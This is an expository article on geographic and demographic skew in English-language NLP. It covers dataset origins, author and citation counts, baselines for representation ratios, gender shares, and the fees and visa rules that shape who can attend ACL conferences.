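# Geographic and Demographic Skew in English-Language NLP: Datasets, Authors and Fairness

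## What is counted, and what counts as fair representation

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and building of computer systems that handle human language, such as translators, speech recognisers, search engines and chatbots. Nearly all of these systems learn from examples, so their makers need large collections of text and speech. These collections represent the world's people unevenly, and English-language data lean towards the United States, Britain and other wealthy countries. Researchers have measured this skew in several ways, and they disagree about what a fair distribution would look like.

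Many counts start from the ACL Anthology, an open archive of papers from conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a learned society. These are the field's main conferences: the annual ACL meeting, another large conference called EMNLP, and regional meetings for Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific (EACL, NAACL and AACL). Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) started from 119,963 Anthology records dated 1952 to 2025 to build *AtlasNLP*, a country-by-country catalogue of datasets. The choice of venue affects a count. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, compared eleven conferences, journals and workshop series, and found the widest spread of languages at workshops and at LREC, a conference outside the ACL. Such counts miss most datasets that companies or governments release without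 a paper.

### The data behind a language model

A language model is a program trained to predict words. Developers usually begin with a web corpus, a large collection of text from web pages, and use a program called a quality filter to select which pages to keep. In pre-training, the model predicts a missing or following word, compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts its internal numbers, repeating this an enormous number of times. Nobody has to label the text. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote in a 2019 essay in The Gradient, *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, that BERT, an early Google model, was trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

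In a labelled dataset, a person called an annotator has added the answer that the system should give, such as the translation of a sentence or a verdict on whether a post is abusive. Developers train the model further on these examples, which is called fine-tuning. Chatbot makers also pay annotators to choose the better of two replies, then train the model to produce replies like the ones they preferred. Joshi and colleagues estimate that competitive translation requires millions of labelled examples and question answering around 100,000.

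A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare systems. Models are not supposed to learn from the benchmark directly, but it still influences how they are built, because developers keep the designs that score well. If all the questions concern American schools and law, developers will not notice when a system fails on Kenyan law.

### From languages to speakers

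Early concerns were about languages rather than countries. Because machine-learning systems of the 2000s contained few hand-written rules of English grammar, many researchers inferred that the same program would work for any language with enough training data. In the blog post *multilingual not lingual at all* (2006), an NLP researcher admitted having claimed this in print "without any experimental substantiation".

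Bender (2009), in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent*, argued that a program with no English grammar in it can still depend on English. Bender's main example was the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words just before it. It suits English, where word order is fairly fixed and most words have few forms. In a language whose words take many forms, each form turns up rarely and the model has too little to learn from. Bender then checked the 119 long papers at the ACL's 2008 conference. Sixteen explicitly claimed their methods would carry over to other languages, and seven of those had tested more than one. English accounted for 63% of the studies that dealt with one language at a time.

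Bender's longer version, *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (2011), added the 2009 EACL conference. Of 45 papers there that studied only English, 33 never explicitly named the language. Bender asked authors to name it every time, and in 2019 several colleagues independently began calling this the Bender Rule. These tallies depend on the unit counted. Sabrina Mielke put English at 87% for the same 2008 conference, which differs from Bender's figure because Mielke divided by papers and Bender by studies of a language. Researchers have since done much more work on other languages, though Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) note in *What is “Typological Diversity” in NLP?* that the improvements reach only a small subset of them.

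Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, turned from languages to the people who speak them. Ethics was then nearly absent from the field's literature, and their search of the Anthology for words beginning with "ethic" returned three results. They borrowed the term WEIRD from psychology, where it stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Psychologists had drawn most of their research participants from such populations and assumed the findings held for everyone. Hovy and Spruit saw the same mistake in NLP, where the usual methods rely on new text resembling the training text. When the new text comes from a different group of people, the system does worse or fails. They cited studies in which leading systems were less accurate for young people and ethnic minorities.

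### Four different counts

Writers on the subject often conflate four things that need to be counted separately. In an invented example, a team at a university in Beijing collects restaurant reviews by customers in Chicago and pays workers in Nairobi to label each one positive or negative.

- The authors work in China. Counts of authors rely on the affiliations printed on papers, and an affiliation is not a nationality: a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American.
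- The producer country, where the dataset was made, is also China. Nwatu and colleagues take this from affiliations too, but only for papers that contribute a dataset, which leaves out most of what authors publish.
- The represented country, whose people or text the dataset contains, is the United States.
- The annotators are in Kenya, and their sense of what a positive review sounds like becomes the correct answer.

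One count can change without the others changing. By 2025, most authors at the field's largest conference had affiliations in China, while the evidence still suggested that English data came largely from the United States and Britain.

### English is not a place

Language is the one thing a dataset's documentation usually records, but knowing that a dataset is in English gives little indication of where it came from. Bender's essay in The Gradient cites estimates of 379 million first-language speakers and 753 million second-language speakers, so about two-thirds of the people who speak English learned another language first. The essay also reports that in August 2019 the LRE Map, a catalogue of language resources, listed 121 resources for "American English" and another 961 simply for "English", which could come from anywhere. For this reason, Nwatu and colleagues never assign a dataset to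 a country merely because it is in English.

A variety of English is the form that a particular national, regional or social group uses, such as Indian, Nigerian or African American English. Varieties differ in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar, and a system that has learned from one may perform worse on another. They also differ within countries, including by social class. Cercas Curry and Talat (2024), in *Classist Tools*, labelled 95,000 utterances from films by the speaker's social class, ethnicity and geographical variety, then tested language modelling, speech recognition and grammar correction systems on them. The systems did worse for less privileged classes. A dataset could therefore match every country's share and still contain mostly the English of educated professionals.

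### The representation ratio and its baseline

To call a group over- or under-represented is to compare two shares. The representation ratio makes the comparison explicit:

representation ratio = (group's share of the data or authors) ÷ (group's share of the baseline)

A ratio of 1 means that the group has exactly its proportional share. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 English texts, with 5,000 (50%) from country A and 600 (6%) from country B. Country A has 4% of the world's population, so its ratio is 50 ÷ 4, or 12.5. Country B has 3%, so its ratio is 6 ÷ 3, or 2. Both have more than their share. The table uses the same corpus and changes only the baseline; all its figures are invented.

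| Baseline | A's share of baseline | A's ratio | B's share of baseline | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4% | 12.5 | 3% | 2.0 |
| First-language English speakers | 60% | 0.83 | 1% | 6.0 |
| All English speakers | 25% | 2.0 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Internet users | 5% | 10.0 | 2% | 3.0 |
| Universities | 10% | 5.0 | 1.5% | 4.0 |

B has 60% of its proportional share of the corpus when the baseline is all English speakers, but six times its share when the baseline is first-language speakers alone. A, the source of half the corpus, is slightly underrepresented on the first-language baseline.

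Bender compared the 2008 conference papers with world population, by language family. Indo-European languages accounted for 85% of the single-language studies and 45% of the world's people, a ratio of about 1.9. For Sino-Tibetan, the family that includes Mandarin, the shares were 4% and 22%, a ratio of under 0.2. Niger-Congo languages, with 6% of the world's people, did not appear at all. Bender's 2011 paper recommends small samples of languages that differ in structure, history and geography, rather than shares proportional to population. That is a sensible standard for testing whether a method works in general, since one more relative of English adds little to the test, however many people speak it.

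Joshi and colleagues count native speakers when they compare how well languages are represented. Dutch has 29 million speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali has 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. Dutch therefore has more than 200 times as many articles per speaker. Counting native speakers works for those two languages, but for English it would leave out the 753 million people who speak it as a second language.

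Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, lists three possible standards for the geographic distribution of authors: equal representation for every region, shares that mirror population, and shares that reflect the number of universities. Tint does not choose among them and calls the right proportion "highly arguable". The list is best read as Tint's own, because the papers cited for two of the standards are about other subjects. *Is academia becoming more localised?* (Fitzgerald, Ojanperä and O'Clery, 2021), cited for the university standard, is about which countries' researchers write papers together. *The Geography of Research Funding* (Skupien and Rüffin, 2019), cited for the population standard, is about how research funders discuss collaboration between rich and poor countries.

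Universities are a reasonable baseline because a country without them can hardly send many authors to a conference. But if a shortage of universities partly explains why a country is missing from the data, dividing by universities hides the effect of that shortage. Nwatu and colleagues found that countries with more universities do have more datasets about them (a correlation of 0.65). Similarly, internet users are a natural baseline for web text, because only people who are online can write it, but dividing by them takes unequal internet access as given.

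The right baseline depends on the question. If the question is whether English-language systems serve their users fairly, the strongest candidate is all English speakers, including second-language speakers, because they are all potential users. Even then, a ratio of 1 does not guarantee enough data. A country with 0.1% of English speakers would have ten texts in the invented corpus, too few to train or test anything. Hovy and Spruit suggest cutting back the over-represented group in the training data to even out the distribution, which points towards equal rather than proportional shares.

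### Three kinds of unfairness

Hovy and Spruit describe social justice as equal opportunity for people "to access resources, get their voice heard, and be represented in society". Applied to data and authors, this definition suggests three separate complaints.

Unequal performance means that a system makes more mistakes for some people than for others. It is the easiest of the three to measure, given test data from each group.

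Unequal portrayal concerns how a system's output describes people. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) treats it as representational harm and traces it to the social setting in which people write texts and build systems, giving the use of "he" to mean everyone as one example. Research can also cause this harm. Hovy and Spruit warn that if studies repeatedly report that a group's language is hard to process, readers may come to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal.

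Unequal say is about who decides which problems deserve work and what counts as a right answer. People can object to it even when no system is faulty. A speech recogniser might transcribe Nigerian speakers perfectly even though no Nigerian helped design it. A chatbot might understand Indian English without error and still describe India in stereotypes.

### From skew to unfair treatment

When a country has a shortage of authors, its people have less say in research. Whether they are also treated worse as a result depends on whether authors' choice of topics affects the data, the data affect how well systems perform, and performance affects how people are treated. Each of these steps is a hypothesis, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

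Authors may have less choice of topic than the chain requires. Hovy and Spruit point out that English gives access to the biggest market, and that its ready-made tools make new ideas easy to try. Bender also cites pressure from funders and the need to compare results on shared datasets. Researchers in Beijing or Nairobi face much the same incentives as those in Boston, so a more international set of authors might still study the same American data.

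Research topics are also only loosely linked to data. People wrote most web text for reasons unrelated to research, and its geography depends on who is online and which pages the filters keep. Labelled datasets follow research topics more closely, but Nwatu and colleagues found that outsiders produce most of the datasets about many countries.

The claim that data shape performance is the best grounded of the four, because a system learns only from what its makers give it. But a gap in performance does not prove a gap in data. Bender's counter-example is software that turns spelling into pronunciation, which did worse on English than on German, Dutch or French because English spelling is so irregular, even though English was by far the most studied language. Some varieties or recordings may also be harder for reasons other than neglect, and a fair test has to rule those reasons out.

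How a system's performance affects the way people are treated depends on how the system is used. Hovy and Spruit contrast an email that addresses someone by the wrong gender, which is a small annoyance, with a program that guesses a person's religion or sexual orientation at the same error rate. Better performance can also lead to worse treatment. Bender notes that language technology is also used for surveillance, which is likely to harm minorities who already face discrimination the most, so some groups may benefit from being left out.

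## Counts of authors and citations

The ACL Anthology records who wrote each paper but not where they work. Researchers who want to count authors by country therefore have to extract affiliations from the papers themselves, and their methods affect the results.

### From a printed affiliation to a country

Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, started with the 71,568 papers in the Anthology as of January 2022. Their software converted each PDF to text, isolated the header where authors print their affiliations, and searched it for a country. If it found none, it searched for a university and took the country from a list of about 18,000 universities. This produced one country for 48,815 papers, several for 7,062 and none for 14,818, about a fifth of the total.

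The researchers then assigned countries to 1,000 randomly chosen papers by hand. The software's answer was exactly right for 845 of them. In most of the other cases, it had missed one country or found none. Rungta and colleagues argue that these errors depend on how a venue formats its papers, not on the country. But if a regional conference used a template that the software could not read, many of that region's papers would drop out of the count.

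Other researchers have looked only at first authors. *Using NLP to quantify the environmental cost and diversity benefits* (Przybyła and Shardlow, 2022) estimates emissions from conference travel and assumes one traveller per paper. Their software took the first place name after the first author's surname, and Google's mapping service converted it to a country. Where a paper gave no address, they used the most common location among other papers with the same email domain. That left 0.8% of addresses unknown, but it could misplace some authors. A company with laboratories in Seattle and Beijing may well have a single email domain, and all its missing addresses would then be assigned to whichever laboratory publishes more.

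Each country's total also depends on the counting rule. Suppose a doctoral student in Nairobi is first author on a paper with four colleagues in Boston. If only the first author counts, the paper is Kenyan. If all authors count equally, it is one-fifth Kenyan. If each country gets full credit, Kenya and the United States gain one paper each. First-author counts come closest to showing who did the work, because in NLP the first author usually does most of the research and writing.

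None of these methods can identify where a researcher comes from. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of African NLP research, counts papers by institution. The University of Pretoria has the most with 53, followed by Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38. The top nine institutions include four African universities and four universities in the United States, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The other is Masakhane, a grassroots organisation for African-language research, which no list of universities would assign to a country.

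Some of the authors at the foreign universities are probably Africans studying or working abroad. They should count towards Africa's share if the complaint is that Africans have too little say in research, but not if it is that African universities lack money and staff.

Company researchers also complicate these counts. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of technology companies' presence in NLP research, found that 35% of American authors at the ACL's 2022 conference had company affiliations, compared with 31% of Chinese authors and 19% of European ones. In its count for the whole Anthology, Mexico and Germany each had 5% of all company affiliations, but Mexico was not among the top five countries when the researchers checked the 2022 papers by hand. Mexico's 5% could be real or a software error.

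*The State of NLP Literature* (Mohammad, 2019) used a much rougher proxy for geography, the languages named in paper titles. "Chinese" appeared in 1,952 titles, "English" in 1,339, "French" in 784 and "Swahili" in eight. English came second only because authors who study it often do not mention it. Titles give some idea of which languages people study, but a paper about Chinese can come from Pittsburgh.

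### Authors up to 2021

*Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) described the lack of geographical diversity in NLP authorship as "widely acknowledged and documented". It cited a 2019 study by Andrew Caines, among other work. *Trends in Natural Language Processing*, a blog review of the ACL's 2019 conference, attributed most of the field's growth to North America and Asia, led by the United States and China. Most of South America and Africa, and many European countries, were falling behind.

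The ACL's published figures for 2017 cover the 1,767 people who attended its annual meeting in Vancouver, because it had no complete membership data that year. Tint incorrectly describes them as statistics on members and authors. Of the attendees, 55% came from the Americas, 23% from Asia-Pacific and 19% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with 3% unknown. The ACL warned that counting attendees probably introduced a geographical bias, and Vancouver is easier to reach from elsewhere in North America than from Africa.

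The regions are also too broad to be very useful. South America, which has few NLP researchers, is grouped with North America, and Africa with Europe. The ACL's figures for its Fellows, senior researchers honoured for their contributions, do not depend on who could travel to Vancouver. Of the 46 Fellows, 34 were from the Americas and six from each of the other two regions. But fellowship rewards long careers, so the list better reflects who led the field in earlier decades than who worked in it in 2017. The ACL intended to publish statistics every year, but Tint found none more recent.

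Rungta and colleagues found that authors in North America and Western Europe had published 65% of the papers in the Anthology, while authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia had published a combined 3.7%. Those last three regions have roughly 30% of the world's people, so their representation ratio relative to population is about 0.12. The countries with the fewest papers also tend to have the most languages. Indonesia, for example, has 710 languages and Nigeria has 524.

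The first-author count shows the same pattern. Przybyła and Shardlow found authors in 135 countries, but the United States, China and Germany produced half of the papers. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when every country has an equal share and approaches 1 when one country has everything. By this measure, authorship became more evenly spread for most of the period from 1965 to 2020, but the trend reversed in 2013.

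All these figures cover only published papers, so we cannot tell from them whether a region has few papers because its researchers submit little, perhaps deterred by conference fees or visas, or because reviewers reject their work. Rungta and colleagues write of disparities in acceptance, but they had no data on rejected papers and leave rejection rates to future work. They also cite Kenneth Church, who argues that organisers can make a difference. EMNLP's organisers actively accepted papers from Asia in the early 2000s, when other conferences did so less often, and Church considers this one reason for EMNLP's success.

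### The citation gap

Citations are a rough measure of whose work other researchers use, and they affect careers because universities and funders take them into account. Rungta and colleagues counted citations from one Anthology paper to another and compared the ten countries with the most papers. American papers had by far the highest average, and the British and Canadian averages were also high. Between 2000 and 2021, the gap between the highest and lowest averages grew from 6.3 citations per paper to 15.1.

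The paper concludes that the disparity is increasing, but this figure is weak evidence for it. The averages are cumulative, and the number of new papers that can cite old ones has grown enormously, so all ten averages would tend to rise. If one country's average goes from 4 to 8 and another's from 10 to 20, the difference doubles while the ratio stays the same.

Median citation counts differ less between countries than averages do. In 2021 the median American paper had six citations and the median Indian paper had three. A small number of very highly cited papers, mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada, therefore account for much of the gap in averages. The gap is much larger for older papers. Papers from the most-cited and least-cited of the ten countries differed by an average of about 3.5 citations one or two years after publication, and by about 23 after 15 years. The 15-year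 figure covers only papers published in 2006 or earlier, because newer papers had not reached that age by 2021.

Rungta and colleagues compared papers from the same venue to test whether American papers are cited more because they appear at more prestigious conferences. The median American paper had more citations than the venue's overall median at all 13 venues, and the median British paper did at ten. The median Japanese paper fell below the overall median at 12 venues, and the median Chinese and Indian papers did at all 13.

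American authors might also work on more popular topics. The researchers sorted papers into ten topics using common two-word phrases in titles, and American papers were above the median in every topic. They then compared the United States with China in three topics where the two countries had published fairly similar numbers of papers.

| Topic | Median citations, US papers | Median citations, Chinese papers |
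|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 7.0 (82 papers) | 4.0 (65 papers) |
| Dependency parsing | 10.5 (96 papers) | 7.5 (68 papers) |
| Relation extraction | 10.0 (100 papers) | 6.0 (81 papers) |

Venue and topic therefore do not explain the gap on their own. Publication date might explain part of it, because if more of the Chinese papers are recent, they have had less time to collect citations. The comparisons by venue and by topic do not account for this. The comparison of papers of the same age does, but it combines all venues and topics. A better test would hold venue, topic and age constant. Even then, differences in quality, prestige or personal contacts could remain, and Rungta and colleagues say they do not investigate causes. Their count also omits citations from major machine-learning conferences outside the Anthology, such as ICML and ICLR, and from local venues that publish in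 other languages.

Authors in each of the ten countries cited work from their own country most. On average, American papers received 18.5% of the references, British papers 10.9%, German papers 9.5% and Canadian papers 6.3%. About 29% went to papers from other countries outside the ten. These shares partly reflect how much each country publishes, so they do not by themselves show a preference for American or British work.

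References became more evenly spread among the ten countries between 2000 and 2021, as the average Gini coefficient fell from 0.60 to 0.39. Rungta and colleagues find this encouraging and calculate that the coefficient would take another 39 years to reach zero at the same rate. Zero is an odd target, though, because authors would have to cite all ten countries equally, regardless of how much each had published.

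### Collaboration between regions

Joint papers could give researchers in poorly represented regions a way into the field. Rungta and colleagues counted papers with authors in more than one country. North American researchers wrote 2,003 with colleagues in Europe and 1,525 with colleagues in Asia. Researchers in Africa and South America wrote few joint papers, and these were more often with colleagues in Asia and Europe than in North America.

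From 2000 to 2021, the Gini coefficient for Africa's collaborations rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and South America's from 0.41 to 0.61. The authors describe this as decreased collaboration, but the coefficient measures how unevenly a region's joint papers are distributed among its partners, not how many there are. If African researchers wrote far more joint papers in 2021 than in 2000, but most of the new ones were with Europe, the coefficient could still rise. The small number of joint papers is better evidence of isolation than the rising coefficient.

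### The shift to China

Among authors with company affiliations at the 2022 ACL conference, *The Elephant in the Room* found 40% in the United States, 32% in China and 5% in Britain. By 2025, China had apparently overtaken the United States by a wide margin. The figures below come from *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a post on CSPaper, a forum about peer review in computer science. A dash means that the post has no figure. The ratios in the last column are approximate and use world population as the baseline.

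| Country | First authors, 2024 | First authors, 2025 | All authors, 2025 | Representation ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30.5% | 51.3% | 51.0% | 3.0 |
| United States | 29.5% | 14.0% | 18.6% | 4.4 |
| South Korea | – | 5.2% | 3.4% | 5.4 |
| Britain | 4.5% | – | 2.9% | 3.4 |
| Germany | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.5 |
| India | 3.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1 |

The post gives no source for these numbers. It has no 2024 figures for all authors, so only the first-author columns allow a comparison between years. It is also unclear about whether the roughly 20,000 authors wrote all 8,360 papers submitted to the conference or only the 3,100 or so accepted.

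That uncertainty affects the comparison with 2024. According to Joanne, submissions rose by 70% in a year, which implies about 4,900 in 2024. If the shares refer to submissions in both years, papers with a Chinese first author rose from about 1,500 to 4,300, while papers with an American first author fell from about 1,450 to 1,170. A fall of a fifth during such rapid growth would be surprising. The two years' shares may instead come from different kinds of count, such as accepted papers in one year and submissions in the other.

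Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, should allow an independent check. It has a table of ACL 2025 authors by country and makes its raw data public, although according to the site, missing or ambiguous affiliations can leave entries blank. China's lead is easy to believe given its position in 2022, but the size of the jump in a single year is much less certain.

If the figures are roughly right, authorship at the ACL's main conference is no longer mostly Western. But the United States still has more authors relative to its population than China does, and India, with more people than either, has about a tenth of the share its population would predict. American researchers make up a larger share of all authors than of first authors, while the reverse is true of Indian and South Korean researchers. Perhaps Americans more often join papers led from other countries.

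Authorship has not become less concentrated. China and the United States together accounted for 60.0% of first authors in 2024 and 65.3% in 2025. Joanne lists twelve countries that together account for 90% of all authors. None is in Africa or South America, so all authors from those continents are in the remaining 10%, along with those from most of Europe and much of Asia.

Citations will probably change more slowly than authorship. The conference figures cover a single year, while a country's citation total includes decades of earlier papers, many of them American, that researchers still cite. Rungta and colleagues found that the average for Chinese papers had been growing faster over the eight years to 2021. But their data end before the shift at the ACL conference, so they cannot show whether the papers behind the recent Chinese increase are receiving their share of citations.

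### Gender, race and research topic

Researchers may differ from the people their systems serve in gender as well as geography. Women made up 24% of attendees at the 2017 Vancouver meeting and 30% of ACL Fellows.

Mohammad estimated women's share of first authors from their names, using only names that belonged to one gender at least 99% of the time in US Social Security Administration data on newborns. This method covered 26,637 of 44,896 papers, and women were first authors on 30.3% of those. The annual share peaked at 32.9% in 1999 and had not improved since. Women's share was particularly low for papers with "parsing", "neural" or "unsupervised" in the title, and relatively high for work on dialogue and readability. Women's papers also received fewer citations on average, even when Mohammad compared authors with similar experience. A follow-up in 2020 found that about 29% of authors were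 women.

Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet reveal little about gender, so the name method leaves most of them out. This gap was already serious in 2019. If half the authors at the main conference now work in China, the method would miss a large part of the field.

Figures on race are harder to find. The ACL's 2017 statistics cover only gender and region, and Mohammad notes that the Anthology records no demographic information about authors. Region is a poor substitute for race because it does not distinguish Black Americans from white Americans.

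Tint asked whether the field's diversity is concentrated in research about fairness. The study used three keywords related to fairness ("bias", "fairness" and "ethics") and 12 on other topics, such as "machine translation" and "speech recognition". For each keyword, Tint took the first 50 authors in the Anthology's search results, 750 in total. Tint identified gender from the pronouns on authors' web pages and other profiles. This method, unlike Mohammad's, could include people with Chinese names. Location was the continent of each author's current institution.

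| | Fairness topics (150 authors) | Other topics (600 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.7% | 17.8% |
| North America | 48.0% | 40.3% |
| Europe | 39.3% | 33.0% |
| Asia | 10.0% | 26.5% |
| Oceania | 2.0% | 0% |
| Africa | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| South America | 0% | 0% |

The sampling is the weak point. The Anthology's search uses a Google program that ranks pages by how prominently and recently they use a keyword or similar text. A high rank depends partly on how authors word their titles, and Google can change the ranking at any time. Tint treats the top 50 in each topic as prolific authors, yet none of the 750 appeared under two keywords. Many leading researchers have worked on both language models and machine translation, or both neural networks and word embeddings, so one would expect some overlap. Its absence suggests that the search found pages closely tied to a particular phrase, not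 necessarily the most important people in each area.

The 12 other keywords also come from a list of common terms published in 2020, so they may favour people who became established in the 2010s. Asian institutions account for only 26.5% of the authors in those topics, while China alone had about half of all authors at ACL 2025. Tint's sample therefore does not reliably show who is entering the field now.

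The gender gap is still fairly convincing because it appears across nearly all the keywords. Women were at least 30% of authors for each of the three fairness terms and at most 22% for 11 of the 12 others. The exception was question answering, at 40%. Asia's low share in fairness research is nearly as consistent. At most 12% of authors were in Asia for each fairness term, compared with more than 12% for every other topic except semantic parsing, at 6%.

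The evidence for North America's larger share of authors in fairness research is much weaker. The difference comes entirely from the keyword "fairness", where 64% of authors were in North America. For "bias" and "ethics" the figure was 40%, the same as in the other topics. Tint also argues that fairness research is more diverse in one respect, because its authors come from more continents. This claim depends on three researchers in Oceania and one in Africa, and the only other African researcher in the sample was found under speech recognition.

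## Who can attend: fees, visas, locations and subsidies

Conference organisers' rules and reports give some evidence about who could afford the trip, who failed to get a visa, and who stayed at home and presented by video. Author counts do not include this information. Attendance also affects authorship, because ACL conferences generally require at least one author of each accepted paper to register and may drop the paper if nobody does.

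### Where the conferences meet

The ACL's conferences move from city to city. The table lists some of their hosts.

| Region | Host cities |
|---|---|
| North America | La Jolla (ACL 1979), College Park (ACL 1999), Vancouver (ACL 2017), Toronto (ACL 2023), San Diego (ACL 2026) |
| Europe | Florence (ACL 2019), Dublin (ACL 2022), Vienna (ACL 2025) |
| Asia | Singapore (ACL 2009), Hong Kong (EMNLP 2019), Abu Dhabi (EMNLP 2022), Bangkok (ACL 2024), Suzhou (EMNLP 2025), Mumbai (AACL 2025) |
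| Australia | Sydney (ACL 2006), Melbourne (ACL 2018) |
| Africa | Rabat (EACL 2026) |

Przybyła and Shardlow tried to measure whether a conference brings in researchers from the surrounding region. They knew both where the first author worked and where the event took place for 51,116 of the 60,572 Anthology papers in their count of first authors. The average distance was 4,988 km each way, and the longest, from New Zealand to Spain, was 19,888 km. They assumed one traveller per paper, which is crude because one person may present several papers and several people may travel for one. A better estimate would need registration data, which are not public.

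They then compared these trips with those the same authors would have made if they had picked events at random. Trips of a few hundred kilometres were much more common than chance would predict, and trips of around 10,000 km were much rarer. Most of the countries whose authors stayed close to home had fairly low incomes, such as Serbia, the Philippines and Bulgaria. Authors in the Middle East, mostly in wealthy countries, travelled furthest relative to chance.

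This fits the idea that cost keeps people away from distant conferences, but the comparison includes events that would attract local people anyway. TALN, for example, is a French-language conference, and RANLP takes place in Bulgaria. If Bulgarian researchers often publish at RANLP, those trips will be short wherever the ACL holds its annual meeting. A more direct test would follow one conference as it moves and check whether a region's share of authors rises in the years it hosts.

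Przybyła and Shardlow also weighed diversity against carbon emissions. They measured diversity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient and found that conferences were spread more evenly across countries (0.38) than authors were (0.11). They estimated emissions from British government figures for flights, and for trains on trips under 500 km. Emissions per paper stayed at roughly 0.8 to 1.2 tonnes from 1970 to 2019, because more efficient aircraft offset longer journeys. Total emissions grew with the field, from 1,000 tonnes in 1998 to more than 6,000 in 2018.

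The jump in 2018 came when ACL met in Melbourne and LREC met in Miyazaki, Japan, far from the Europeans and North Americans who usually attend. The study singles out the ACL meetings in Melbourne, Sydney and Singapore for very long journeys and little diversity. EACL conferences were more diverse than others for the same distance, and LREC, usually held around the Mediterranean, had by far the most diversity for its short journeys. Moving a conference far away therefore does not guarantee a wider range of authors.

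However, counting countries gives Europe an advantage. A meeting in Vienna can draw on a dozen countries within a short train ride or flight, while a meeting in India that attracted people from every Indian state would score as if they all came from one country. The measure also ignores population, so an extra author from Luxembourg can raise the score as much as one from Nigeria.

The study found no events in Africa up to 2019, although LREC met in Marrakech in 2008. The ACL held one of its own conferences, EACL 2026, in Morocco, which helps North African researchers most. Nairobi is roughly 6,000 km from both Rabat and Vienna.

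Similarly, the conferences in Suzhou and Mumbai spared Chinese and Indian authors a visa application and a long flight, but required both of many other people. A large Chinese turnout in Suzhou would not prove that the location mattered, because authors in China apparently made up about half of all authors at ACL 2025 in Vienna. Measuring the effect would require attendance figures by country for several successive EMNLP conferences.

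### What it costs to present a paper

At EMNLP 2025 in Suzhou, authors paid $200 to present in person or $100 to present virtually, on top of the registration fee, according to ACL's *2025 EMNLP Conference Registration* page. The ACL charged the same amounts for EACL 2026 in Rabat and warned that it would remove unregistered papers from the proceedings. EACL's requirement to present also covered Findings papers, which are accepted but do not make the main conference, according to its *Registration Information* page. ACL 2026 published Findings papers whether or not anyone presented them.

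The ACL charges different rates for industry, academics and students, but a professor in Lagos pays the same academic rate for in-person attendance as one in Zurich. People in some regions qualify for free or cheaper virtual registration. For ACL 2026, a paper qualified only if all its authors were in those regions. A Kenyan team with one co-author in Boston would apparently have lost the discount, even if the co-author had no money to contribute.

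Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, surveyed 75 NLP researchers and interviewed 14 people, mainly about whether authors should post papers online during review, but several interviewees brought up the cost of conferences. One, from North Africa, considered fees and travel a bigger barrier than the anonymity rules, and said that Africa has big laboratories, "but not in NLP". An interviewee from India said that professors there discouraged conference papers because journal articles counted for more in promotions. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they do show that lower conference costs would not solve all of them. The paper recommends lower prices for people with fewer resources and listing more ACL proceedings in Scopus, an index that many universities use to judge publications.

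### ACL 2026 in San Diego

More than 5,000 people attended ACL 2025 in Vienna. The ACL (2026) had to limit attendance in San Diego to 3,500 a day because it had booked the venue before the conference's recent growth. Registration opened on 21 April for one presenting author per paper and for employees of sponsors such as Meta, Apple, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, whether or not they had a paper. Other co-authors and the general public had to wait three weeks, until 12 May.

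The ACL said food and drink alone could cost more than $800 per attendee. It said it subsidised students and academics, and relied on people who paid the higher late rate because early registration fees did not cover its costs. Attendees also had to be ACL members, which cost students $50 and everyone else $100.

Citizens of countries in the US visa waiver programme could usually travel without a visa. Others had to apply for one, which could take one to four months and would normally require an interview at an embassy or consulate, according to ACL's *Conference Venue* page. The non-refundable application fee was about $185, and some nationalities also had to pay for the visa itself. ACL's *Visa information* page for its 2013 conferences had the same estimate of the waiting time, so the estimate may not reflect waits in 2026.

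The timetable was hard on anyone who needed both a visa and financial help. The ACL planned to notify subsidy applicants by 29 May, and the conference began on 2 July. A researcher who waited for that decision before applying for a visa had less than five weeks to get one. After 17 June the ACL accepted no cancellations and would only switch people to virtual attendance, so an author refused a visa after that date could lose most of the in-person fee as well as the visa fee.

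The ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) reports that authors presented 752 of the 2,296 main conference papers (about a third) virtually. It does not give their reasons or locations, so it does not show how many stayed away because of visas. Some may have lacked money, disliked long flights or had children to look after. The organisers scheduled virtual sessions at times that suited Europe and Asia, so they evidently expected many participants there. But citizens of most European countries can visit the United States without a visa, so visas would not explain their absence.

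The limit on attendance may also have led some authors to choose the virtual option early, for fear that places would run out. The ACL aimed to give every paper one place, but it had accepted 4,459 papers, including Findings, for a venue with room for 3,500 people. Everyone could fit only if some authors presented two papers, joined virtually or did not present. A breakdown of the 752 papers by presenters' nationality would help to separate these causes. If people who could travel without a visa were just as likely to stay away as those who needed one, visas would not be the main reason.

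### Getting visas for Vienna

The visa process for ACL 2025 is better documented. ACL's *Visa Chair Handbook* describes how the two volunteers who ran it persuaded Austria's foreign ministry to fast-track conference participants, then sent the ministry applicants' details in three rounds between 19 May and 20 June. Embassies processed these applicants faster than others. The volunteers handled more than 600 emails, about 120 of them urgent.

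Two days before the conference, they surveyed applicants and estimated that about 90% had received their visas in time. They attributed about 70% of the refusals and delays to applicants not following their advice, for example by applying through a commercial visa agency instead of an embassy.

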